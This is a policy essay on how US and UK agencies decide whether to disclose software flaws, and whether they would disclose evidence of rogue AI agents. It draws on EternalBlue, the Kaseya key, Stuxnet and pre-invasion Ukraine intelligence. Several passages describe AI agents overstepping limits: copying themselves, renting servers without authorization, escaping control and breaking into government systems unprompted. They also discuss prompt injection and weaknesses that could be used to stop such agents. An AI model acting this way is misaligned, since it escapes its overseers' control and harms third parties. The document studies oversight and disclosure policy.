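SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* compared the British and American processes in 2018 and suggested that Britain's choice of a defensive organisation as arbiter might indicate more concern for harm at home. But the arbiter, the NCSC's chief executive, judges requests from colleagues at GCHQ, while the American VEP gives departments outside the intelligence world a permanent vote. Each process exempts flaws that the other country has shared, so a flaw that GCHQ passes to the NSA would normally be reviewed only in Britain.

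Britain has the stronger outside inspection. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) began overseeing the process at GCHQ's request, and its paper *The Equities Process* dates the legal basis for this work to regulations of December 2022. Inspectors visited twice in 2019 and observed a board meeting. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, they found careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. They also recommended better oversight by ministers. Combined risk matters because a panel can have a good reason to keep each of fifty flaws secret and still leave the country badly exposed if they are stolen.

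### Two American outcomes

The NSA suffered such a theft with EternalBlue, its attack code for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used the code for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained a collection of NSA tools and advertised them by name. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

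Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, treats the NSA's report to Microsoft as reasonable policy. Under this policy, an agency keeps a flaw while it believes nobody else has it, and gets it fixed as soon as that changes. Weaver would probably run the NSA or GCHQ this way. But this default is much weaker than the charter's, because an agency can believe for years that nobody else has the flaw. The policy also relied on the NSA noticing the theft. Even with two months' warning, many organisations had not installed the patch by the time WannaCry spread.

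EternalBlue is imperfect evidence about the current VEP. The NSA used it partly during years when, by Daniel's account, agencies were not following the process, and there is no public record of the board approving its retention.

In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for finding and reporting a Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601. Windows checks digital certificates to confirm that a program or website comes from its claimed source, and the flaw let an attacker forge a certificate that Windows would accept. Malicious software could therefore appear to come from a trusted company. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 January, and independent researchers published working demonstrations of the attack within days.

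The NSA gave up a powerful technique here before any known attack had used it, so the default of disclosure can work even when a flaw is obviously useful for spying. But the NSA had an unusually strong defensive interest, because the Pentagon and much of the American government depended on the same Windows certificates. It also chose to publicise this case when it wanted to rebuild trust with industry. One disclosure doesn't show how often the board decides to keep a flaw secret.

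Even when an agency discloses a flaw, outsiders have trouble telling what led to the disclosure. When the NCSC reported BlueKeep, another serious Windows flaw, in 2019, Weaver could think of three explanations, all of which would end with the same patch from Microsoft. GCHQ might have found the flaw and disclosed it at once, used it until an adversary learned of it, or caught an adversary using it.

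### Whether a sighting would enter the process

Suppose the agent at the hosting firm breaks into a second company through an unknown flaw in its server software. The agency copies the attack code and later discovers a way to interfere with the agent. The agency now knows about a software flaw, a weakness in the agent, and the agent's existence, and the charter treats these three pieces of information very differently.

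The equities process plainly covers the flaw in the server software, which is new, unknown to the vendor and already being exploited by an outside party. Under the 2010 rules, board members who learned that an outside party was exploiting a flaw they had kept secret had one business day to reconsider. Most of the defensive criteria would also favour disclosure. Disclosure is therefore likely, although the board would have less freedom if an ally had supplied the information under a restrictive agreement, and the NSA might object if it was using the same flaw.

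But the vendor can write a patch from a description of the flaw alone, without knowing who was using it. Microsoft's advisory for a flaw that a rogue AI agent had exploited could look just like one for a flaw that a graduate student had found. The VEP could work as intended, in a week or two, and the public would learn only that some server software needed an update.

A weakness in the agent is harder to classify. If the ordinary software around the agent's model accepts commands from anyone who knows the right address, that is a conventional flaw in an information system. Prompt injection, in which the model is tricked into treating outside text as instructions, probably counts too, but AI companies have known about the general technique for years, so the board might regard a new example as already publicly known. If training has left the model inclined to acquire servers that nobody asked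 for, the charter is a poor fit, because it covers weaknesses that attackers could exploit and this inclination is dangerous even without an attacker.

Patching would not always help either. A company can correct a model that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall a freely downloadable model from a server that a rogue AI already controls. If the weakness is the agency's only means of stopping the AI, publishing it could let the AI, or a person helping it, fix the weakness. Levy's second ground for secrecy, that disclosure would make people less safe, could apply here even if GCHQ had no interest in using the weakness for spying.

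Neither process covers the existence of the agent. An agent that rents servers without permission is an actor exploiting information systems, not a flaw in them. The charter doesn't require agencies to submit what they know about such actors, whether they are hacking groups or rogue AI agents. GCHQ's definition of an equity excludes the agent even more clearly. The Department of Commerce could therefore vote on whether to reveal the flaw in the server software, but not on whether to reveal that the agent was exploiting it, and might never learn about the agent.

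### Watching an agent or exposing it

Officials would more likely decide that question through an intelligence gain/loss assessment, which compares the benefit of acting on information with the intelligence collection that would be lost. Joint Publication 3-12, the American military's doctrine for cyber operations, calls for such an assessment before an operation as far as practicable. If Cyber Command wants to disable a server that the NSA is using to read an adversary's messages, someone has to judge whether the attack is worth losing access to them.

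In principle, an agency should act if the harm it would prevent is greater than the value of its access multiplied by the chance of losing that access. If officials value the access at 100 units and think a warning carries a 30 percent risk of exposing it, they should issue the warning when it would prevent more than 30 units of harm. In the hosting firm example, a full public warning might carry a 90 percent risk, and a private warning to the AI provider perhaps 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the form of a disclosure can matter as much as the decision to make one.

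In practice, officials would have trouble estimating every term. The agency knows what its access is worth because it has years of reports on the hostile state's hackers. The harm from the AI agent is speculative and would mostly fall on strangers, so even an honest assessor could easily give too much weight to losing the access. In the VEP, the Treasury or Homeland Security can at least argue for disclosure.

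Delay also carries a different risk when an agent copies itself. Watching for another week might reveal who built it, which other firms host copies, and whether anyone is giving it orders, all of which would make a later shutdown more effective. But the agent may make more copies that week, and some may move to machines the agency cannot see. When the week ends, officials can make the same argument for another. The VEP has time limits and a yearly review to prevent such repeated delays, but no published rule imposes either on a gain/loss assessment.

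### The Kaseya key

The FBI faced a choice of this sort in July 2021. On 2 July the Russian-speaking gang REvil locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses through a flaw in Kaseya's software, which IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. The gang demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock all the files. Swedish supermarkets closed because their tills no longer worked. In September the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had got into the gang's servers, obtained the key and held it for almost three weeks.

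The FBI planned to disrupt REvil, and releasing the key would have alerted the gang to the intrusion. Other agencies agreed to wait. According to the *Post*, officials also judged that the attack was doing less damage than they had first feared. The operation never took place, because REvil's sites went offline on 13 July for unrelated reasons. Kaseya announced on 22 July that it had a key from a "trusted third party", a description that concealed the FBI's role.

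Victims spent the intervening weeks restoring systems from backups or rebuilding them. The owner of a Maryland IT firm with about 120 affected clients described people crying as they asked whether their businesses would survive. By the time the key arrived, many victims had already paid for most of the recovery, so it helped them far less than it would have in the first week.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, defended the delay to a Senate committee. He said that agencies had made the decision together, that operations against such groups take time to organise across several countries, and that engineers had to test the key before giving it to victims. Testing is a weak explanation for a three-week delay, since a specialist working for Kaseya told the *Post* that his company had built and checked a new unlocking tool from the FBI's material in about ten minutes. The planned operation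 is a better reason, because arresting or disabling the gang could have spared future victims. That reason became much weaker on 13 July, yet the FBI kept the key for more than another week.

The VEP did not apply here because a decryption key is not a vulnerability, but the agencies weighed the same interests. They waited even though the victims were known, many were American, and the key was ready to use. Disclosing a sighting of rogue AI would usually have less certain benefits than sharing the key did, so an agency could find a delay even easier to justify if it were running an operation against the AI or using the same access against someone else.

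### The strain from AI-found flaws

AI has meanwhile made the original problem much larger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the increase. Through most of 2025, AI-discovered flaws were reported in single or double digits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos, the restricted model that the NSA has reportedly used for hacking, had by the company's own count found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

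The 500 flaws that one model found are about thirteen times the number the American government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. The VEP handles each flaw separately, with a submission, a notice to ten agencies and, if they disagree, a discussion among experts. Agencies that used such models on a large scale would soon have to sort flaws in batches or let software do the first assessment. Demand for these models is likely to grow. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to the models of every American AI company.

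AI also weakens the assumption that nobody else has found a flaw. A 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, found that the zero-days it examined lasted almost seven years on average before disclosure or an accidental fix, which made keeping one fairly reasonable. If several governments and companies now use similar models to search the same code, they will often find the same flaws, so IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose strategic value. A country with enough computing power could also search for a new flaw whenever it needed one, and would have less need for a stockpile. Both changes strengthen the case for disclosure.

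Slow patching is a reason to delay disclosure. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, so publishing one endangers anyone who is slow to install it, and hospitals and water companies can take months. A board reviewing 500 serious flaws might reasonably disclose them gradually, starting with those that others are most likely to find. But an agency that wanted to keep the best ones for itself could give the same reason for delay.

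The main official response so far is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which President Trump ordered created on 2 June 2026. Forkast reports that the Treasury leads it and that the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are involved. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) presents it as a new way for companies to share flaws found by advanced models. The VEP covers flaws that the government learns of before the vendor does, so a company's report about another company's product might fall under both Gold Eagle and the VEP. The reporting company would want to know whether the NSA could use the flaw before the vendor fixed it.

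*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes a broader reform in its abstract: a coordinated national and international effort that includes vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders. This would involve more than the government agencies that now decide, but the proposal is still about software flaws. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an equities process covering evidence of a rogue AI agent.

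Much of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) could carry over to an equities process for evidence of rogue AI. Officials could start from a presumption of disclosure, give defensive agencies a vote, and set a deadline of days for the first decision. They would need a different rule about who gets the information, because a software flaw has a vendor who can fix it, while an AI agent may have an unknown builder, a provider who doesn't realise it is serving the agent, and victims in several countries. They would also need to decide how confident analysts must be before submitting a case. A software flaw can be tested in a laboratory before anyone submits it, but analysts at a hosting firm might have to submit evidence about thirty servers while still unsure whether a criminal gang was behind them.

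## How offensive use of AI and national policy favour silence

The thirty servers might belong to a criminal gang or to the analysts' own government. In 2026 the US Army was looking for AI agents that could copy themselves across an enemy's network, and a presidential memorandum directed American agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. A government that wants such agents may have reasons to hide a sighting other than protecting a source. Documents and precedents support some of those reasons, while others are guesses about how officials would behave.

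### The June 2026 memorandum

The governing document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. It also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and the attached guidance, which barred some uses of AI and required agencies to list their high-impact systems every year. An official trying to work out whether an unfamiliar AI agent was American might have started with such a list. The new memorandum orders a replacement policy with its own reporting requirements, as well as a classified annex, so a similar list may still exist out of public view.

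Commentators disagree about what the change means. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC (2026) describes the memorandum as removing guardrails in the title of its article, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious stance after a period in which AI companies faced relatively few restrictions. Both views can be right, since a government can supervise companies more closely while adopting their products faster. The agencies' own use of AI matters more than their supervision of companies to how a sighting of rogue AI would be handled.

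The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks, but none of its published orders uses the term. The definition would also fit a rogue agent poorly, because an agent that rents servers without authorization may still be performing very well.

Another provision makes sightings of rogue AI more likely by ordering the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies and uses that threaten the United States. The State Department must draw up a strategy for sharing the findings with allies "as appropriate", but the memorandum does not mention sharing them with the public.

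### The Army's search for attack agents

On 19 October 2026, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on a US Army programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents the Army had circulated to possible contractors. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the Army wants agents that can move through an adversary's network largely on their own, copy themselves to other machines, disable targets and then erase themselves. They would report back as little as possible. The contractor documents say the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and its project page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight."

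No working tool is known to exist. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the programme is in early prototyping, with an event to assess proposals in the second week of October. Army Cyber Command, which runs the programme, did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

A week before Biddle's story, the command's general, Christopher Eubank, gave a more cautious account of its AI agents. He said a human was still in the loop for all the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), but he expected the agents to get more autonomy as they proved themselves. He was describing current practice, while ECHOTRIBBLE's documents describe a tool the Army hopes to have later.

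The interest extends beyond the Army. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Cyber Command's first AI officer, Novotny, describes integrating AI into both attack and defence, and says existing military rules already cover the danger of hitting hospitals and schools. Together with the NSA's reported use of Mythos for hacking, this is good evidence that American agencies want AI for offence, but much weaker evidence that they would hide a rogue agent.

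### When the agent is the state's own

A government would have an obvious reason to stay silent if the agent turned out to be its own. This argument holds only if a state is using such agents, outsiders could come across one, and admitting ownership would harm the state more than saying nothing.

ECHOTRIBBLE shows how hard it would be to tell such an agent from a rogue one. The analysts at the hosting firm became suspicious because they saw self-copying without visible instructions. An authorised tool could also go rogue during a mission. If an agent that seldom reports back strayed onto a network outside its orders, its operators might not know and might be unable to recall it. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked in The Intercept's story whether such an agent might pass through an American water utility on its way to the target and take the utility down too.

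The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread through Windows computers but caused damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. By late September 2010 it had also infected roughly 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network.

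A small security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers in Iran. Two years later the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, and that American officials had been alarmed when it spread. The newspaper attributed the spread to a programming error that let the worm out of the Natanz nuclear plant, but security researchers have questioned this explanation because the earliest infections they could trace were at Iranian companies outside the plant. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation. The FBI investigated the leak to the press, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired American general, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters.

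In the summer of 2010, the Department of Homeland Security published technical advisories to help industrial companies find and remove the Stuxnet worm. The American government warned the public about the worm while staying silent about its own reported role, though the officials who wrote the advisories may not have known where the worm came from. A similar warning about a rogue AI agent would help defenders but leave out who launched the agent and whether anyone could still stop it.

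Stuxnet is only a partial guide because it followed fixed instructions and was built to stop spreading after a date in June 2012, whereas an AI agent could choose a new route or target. There is no public evidence that any government's AI agent has escaped. If one did, official silence would be normal, because American law defines covert action partly by the intention that the government's role will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly." Some members of Congress might still hear of it, since the intelligence committees receive reports on covert action and the Pentagon has to tell the armed services committees about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours.

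Even a false alarm could produce silence. The analysts at the hosting firm would have to ask whether another part of their government owned the agent, and they might not have clearance to hear the answer. If a superior told them to stop looking, they could not tell whether the agent was an American tool, an ally's tool, or something an official had mistaken for one.

### Studying or copying it

An agency might also keep quiet to learn from the AI agent. This would make sense only if the agent had an ability the agency lacked, the agency could observe or copy it, and publicity would prevent the agency from doing so.

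Spy services appear to reuse each other's tools. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group called Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had used a version of an NSA tool in March 2016. The Shadow Brokers did not publish the NSA's version until the following year. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tool from traces of an NSA attack. If so, Buckeye would have lost much of the benefit of reusing the tool by announcing the attack at the time.

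An AI agent would be harder to copy usefully. The agency inside the hosting firm could take the agent's program and notes, but the model making the decisions probably runs on the AI provider's servers. If that provider is American, the agency may already have the model, since the June memorandum aims to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. The agency would be more tempted to copy an agent that carried an unfamiliar foreign model with it.

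Agencies could have a better motive for studying a rogue agent. The memorandum prioritizes research on making AI controllable, and an agent at large might show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. But officials would have to let it keep running, and it might harm someone or copy itself to places they could not see. This motive also supports delaying disclosure more than permanent secrecy, because there would be less reason for secrecy once the agency had learned what it could or the agent had stopped. All of this is conjecture when applied to rogue AI, because no agency has publicly said what it would do with such an agent.

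### Rules that might follow

Publicity about rogue AI might lead to rules that slow the government's own programmes. This worry depends on three premises: a sighting would increase public pressure for regulation, the regulation would apply to the agencies, and officials would keep quiet to prevent it.

Disclosure can lead to limits on agencies. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and two years later Congress ended that programme. But Snowden exposed the agency's own conduct. If the NSA found a rogue AI agent from a commercial laboratory, legislators would be more likely to regulate laboratories than the NSA.

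Early evidence suggests the same. After the summer's incidents, the administration began to consider making AI companies report failures to the government, but nothing comparable was public for the military's own agents. Legislators could still ask why the Army wanted self-copying agents when commercial ones were already escaping, so the second premise is possible but weak.

Plenty of evidence shows that officials dislike delay. According to MeriTalk, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the conference where Eubank spoke that fear should not stop the Army from fully embracing AI. But wanting to move fast is very different from hiding evidence. Avoiding regulation is not a lawful ground for classification, so an official with that motive would have to cite a ground that is lawful, such as protecting sources.

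Political motives can also favour disclosure. Officials could use a sighting of a rogue agent from a Chinese laboratory to argue that America should move faster on AI. If such motives did affect disclosure, governments would probably reveal rogue agents from abroad more readily than those from their own country, and the public would get a distorted picture of where rogue AI comes from.

### Protecting a supplier

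The hosting-firm agent may run on a model from an American company whose products the NSA also uses. If the NSA named the company, the company could face lawsuits and lose customers, and it might suspend the model. Officials who depended on that model would then lose it too. This argument for silence assumes that the NSA could not easily switch to another company, and that officials would value their own access to the model more than issuing a warning.

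The June memorandum partly supports the first assumption. It says earlier governments created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in models from several companies. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. These provisions show that the White House regards dependence as a current problem. If agencies do get several suppliers, they should have less reason to protect any one of them.

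The US government has used secrecy to protect a useful company before. In 2006 customers sued the telephone company AT&T for allegedly helping the NSA's surveillance, and the government intervened, arguing that the case would expose state secrets. The judge refused to dismiss it, but in 2008 Congress gave such companies retroactive immunity. However, the government had sought AT&T's help, so officials were protecting their own programme as much as the company. A laboratory that lost control of an AI agent during a test would have a weaker claim to protection.

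A more recent case counts against the argument. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, the *New York Times* reported. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, then criticised the company by name on television, despite the NSA's reported use of an Anthropic model. He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But the press had already covered the incident, and discussing it exposed no secret source.

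The memorandum could also mean that fewer outsiders know about an incident. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on. Although this makes sense in a war, it might leave the developer unable to shut down a system that went rogue. If the model ran on the government's own machines, the developer might not have the logs either. No commercial provider could then cut off and expose the system, as one could with the hosting-firm agent, and the agency alone would control what became public.

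### Clayton's two jobs

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. In the announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. Its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures.

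The task force held its first meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is responsible for the work on "protocols and mechanisms for labs to provide early warnings" of breaches, hacks and other problems, according to a White House account of the meeting quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to give such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days, which puts its deadline in February 2027.

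Clayton's two jobs could make disclosure either less likely or faster.

| Clayton's duty or power | How it could favour silence | How it could speed up a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The law makes him responsible for protecting sources and methods | He would answer for any access that a warning exposed | He can compare what the access is worth with what other agencies already collect |
| He can declassify an agency's intelligence after consulting its head | Only the president can overrule a refusal | He can release a report that the agency would rather keep |
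| He leads a task force meant to keep America ahead in AI | A frightening sighting of an American agent could damage that goal | He can ask the laboratories whether one of them has lost an agent |
| The task force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff | Political staff can weigh in before the public hears anything | A sighting can reach someone who can order action across the government |

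Clayton has a conflict of interest, though no evidence has emerged that he has suppressed a sighting. When Trump appointed him, he said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would make the risks of AI easier to address. Someone who believes this could sincerely think that keeping a sighting secret served public safety, if publishing it might slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Michael has a similar conflict, because he is building the system that would report AI failures while also promoting the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

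The task force also shortens the path to the president, but by less than it may seem, because a Director of National Intelligence could already take him an urgent report. It adds contact with the laboratories. In the hosting-firm case, Clayton could compare the NSA's report with a laboratory's notice that it had lost track of a test agent. Clayton might then learn within a day what the analysts could not determine on their own.

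That path ends at the White House. In the published descriptions, laboratories send early warnings to the government, but the government has no matching duty to tell laboratories or the public what its agencies find. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Agencies have no published deadline for passing on their own evidence of rogue AI.

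Enforcement could make some cases public. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, and both can bring cases in public courts. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's founding memorandum concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law. An agent that nobody directs doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, although Clayton has said companies are responsible when their products hack a website. If the evidence came from secret access abroad, prosecutors might also have to choose between using it in court and keeping it secret.

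### Agencies as targets and defenders

Agencies also have a reason to warn others, because rogue agents can attack governments. The visa applications reached a State Department website, and Help Net Security reports that AI agents broke into Australian government computers without anyone telling them to attack anything. Even the CIA has had its systems breached. If an agency kept every sighting secret, its own networks might be harmed by an agent that other defenders could have helped it find.

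American policy emphasises this defensive work. A second memorandum in June aimed to strengthen the computer systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Klare discusses, seeks grant money for developing AI that finds software flaws. Through a programme called Project Griffin, the Army is also seeking agents that can detect malicious activity on its networks and respond without waiting for a person. Such agents would work better if their developers could study real attacks by rogue AI.

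Defensive agencies also need companies to be candid with them. A laboratory will be more willing to report an embarrassing escape if the government shares useful information in return. The main June memorandum directs the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and those partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence. American agencies have also joined allies in publishing guidance on AI agents.

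But information that helps defenders can also expose a government's own offensive tools. A public guide to recognising self-copying agents would help hospitals and power companies find a rogue one, but it would also help Iran or China find an American one. An agency that wanted to keep a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE hidden might therefore prefer to leave out the most useful signs. No public record shows an agency doing this with AI agents, but governments already face the same conflict over software flaws.

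Private warnings let an agency avoid much of that conflict. It can block the AI agent on government networks, alert military contractors and warn the AI provider without a public statement. These steps would not be enough against an agent that needed no provider and was breaking into small companies in many countries, because the agency could not contact every possible victim. A public warning would then be the only practical way to reach most of them.

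## How the United States and Britain disclosed intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence warning of the attack. This was strategic disclosure, the deliberate release of intelligence to change what an adversary, an ally or the public does. It is the best recent evidence that governments will sometimes risk losing valuable access to intelligence to warn people. The warnings were correct but did not prevent the invasion.

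### Private warnings first

By October 2021, American agencies had intercepts, satellite images and reports from human sources that pointed to a large Russian offensive on several fronts. President Biden's advisers briefed him in the middle of that month, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph (Jones, 2026). At the end of October, Biden told the French, German, Italian and British leaders about the intelligence at a summit in Rome. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible.

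In early November Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director and a former ambassador to Moscow, to tell the Kremlin what Washington had seen. Putin was isolating on the Black Sea coast because of COVID-19, so they spoke by phone. Burns said the United States believed Russia was preparing to invade. Putin ignored this and complained about an American warship, according to Shaun Walker's *A War Foretold* (2026), a *Guardian* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 insiders. When Burns got home, Biden asked whether Putin would invade, and Burns said yes.

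The United States therefore confronted Russia in private first, while Putin could still back down without the public learning that anyone had caught him planning an invasion.

The CIA and MI6 warned Kyiv in memos at the end of October, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken briefed President Zelensky a few days later. In mid-November Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to NATO in Brussels. Some of her listeners thought the Russian troops were there for an exercise or a bluff, and others feared that a strong response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. President Biden told his team to share as much as possible with allies and suggested declassifying some of the intelligence for the public.

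The public campaign began on 3 December, when officials gave the *Washington Post* a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. They predicted an offensive early in 2022 by as many as 100 battalion tactical groups (self-contained units with their own armour and artillery) and about 175,000 troops. Half of those groups were already in place. The White House had arranged the disclosure, but the officials spoke anonymously, so a reader could have taken the story for an ordinary leak.

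### From troop counts to plots

The December release mostly described things a satellite can photograph. In January and February, more of the releases concerned secret plots. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, suggest that the main aim may have shifted from deterring an invasion to undermining Russia's justification for one.

On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on its own side and blame Ukraine. Six days later the United States accused Russian intelligence of recruiting Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation, and named four people.

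Britain followed on 22 January, when the Foreign Office said Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of Ukraine's parliament, to head a puppet government. It also named four former politicians with links to Russian intelligence. Murayev ridiculed the claim and pointed out that Russia had banned him from entering. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told Parliament on 25 January that Britain had declassified "compelling intelligence" to help achieve credible deterrence.

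On 3 February the State Department said Russia planned to film a fake atrocity, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked the department's spokesman, Ned Price, where the declassified information was. Price said he had just delivered it, and Lee replied that Price had only made a series of allegations. Lee had a point, because Price was asking reporters to accept a specific story without showing them any evidence.

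A week later American analysts told the White House that the attack might come around 16 or 17 February. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly told Americans to leave Ukraine because the invasion could begin "any day now". Newspapers reported 16 February as the likely date, but no invasion came that day. Russia said it was pulling troops back, but American officials said it had instead added perhaps 7,000.

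On 17 February, Blinken told the United Nations Security Council that Russia would invent a pretext, perhaps a bombing or a chemical attack, and hold theatrical emergency meetings in Moscow. He said it would then attack with missiles, bombs and tanks, and that Kyiv would be among the targets. The same day, Britain's defence ministry posted a map on Twitter of the routes it thought Russian forces might take. After the invasion, its Defence Intelligence branch published daily updates on the war. The updates often used phrases such as "highly likely", which British analysts match to a fixed scale of probabilities.

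On the evening of 22 February, officials meeting in Washington heard that the full-scale attack was about to start. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still at the State Department after seeing Blinken. Two officials left the meeting to write something they could show him, and within 15 minutes one of them had obtained clearance and delivered it. They had in effect produced a tearline, a version of a classified report that can be shared more widely without revealing the source. Russia invaded at four in the morning on 24 February.

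### Who asked for releases and who cleared them

Policy officials asked for the releases, and the agencies decided what was safe to disclose. A team under the National Security Council picked out classified items that might disrupt Russia's planning or propaganda, and intelligence experts told the team which parts it could use. Haines said officials from different agencies had "an opportunity to weigh in on anything before it went out the door".

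Before the invasion, the people who wanted to use the intelligence went looking for it, which they could do because Russia's build-up was already the subject of constant briefings. This is roughly the reverse of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the agency that knows about a flaw has to bring it to the board. White House officials could ask for the release of a rogue AI sighting only if they already knew about it.

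Biden's support also mattered, because the agencies were hesitant. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 with soldiers in unmarked uniforms, senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from publishing what it knew. Biden was vice president then, and several of his later advisers also served under Obama.

Jones lists eight principles that the Biden administration set for such releases. A release had to support a defined policy goal, fit with the government's other measures, prioritize work with allies, and add something that open sources lacked. It had to be convincing and easy for its audience to understand. Officials had to weigh its benefits against the risk to sources and coordinate it with other agencies through the usual channels. Some of these principles conflict, because new and convincing information is the most likely to expose a source.

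In late 2021 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, concluded that an invasion was highly likely. That judgement led officials to begin vetting material from GCHQ, MI6 and their American partners for public release. One British insider described highly classified material that was on his desk one day and public the next. In early February 2022 the government set up the Government Information Cell, which drew on specialists in analysis, communications and behavioural science. The cell published in Russian, Ukrainian, German, Arabic and Mandarin, and used advertising agencies to reach audiences that might distrust an official British account.

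Both governments protected their sources mainly by publishing conclusions without the evidence. Dylan and Maguire distinguish between raw intelligence, such as a recorded call; finished intelligence, such as a written assessment; and "intelligence-led communications", which are statements based on intelligence. Apart from satellite images and confidential briefings to trusted journalists, most releases before the invasion were intelligence-led communications.

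Allies got more detail, though its origin was often obscured. They sometimes had little time to use it before it became public. One European official recalled getting classified briefings from the Americans and reading the same information in the *New York Times* a few hours later.

### The legacy of Iraq

Many of the people hearing these warnings remembered Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell, then the American secretary of state, said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. George Tenet, the CIA's director, sat behind him. Powell played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs, and presented drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq six weeks later, and inspectors found no stockpiles. The story of the laboratories came mainly from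 an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

Powell had shown the public much more raw intelligence than Price or Blinken did in 2022, and his main conclusion was wrong. The recordings were genuine, but American analysts misread them. An audience therefore can't judge a claim by how much secret material comes with it, and the same would apply if a minister presented network records from a rogue AI agent.

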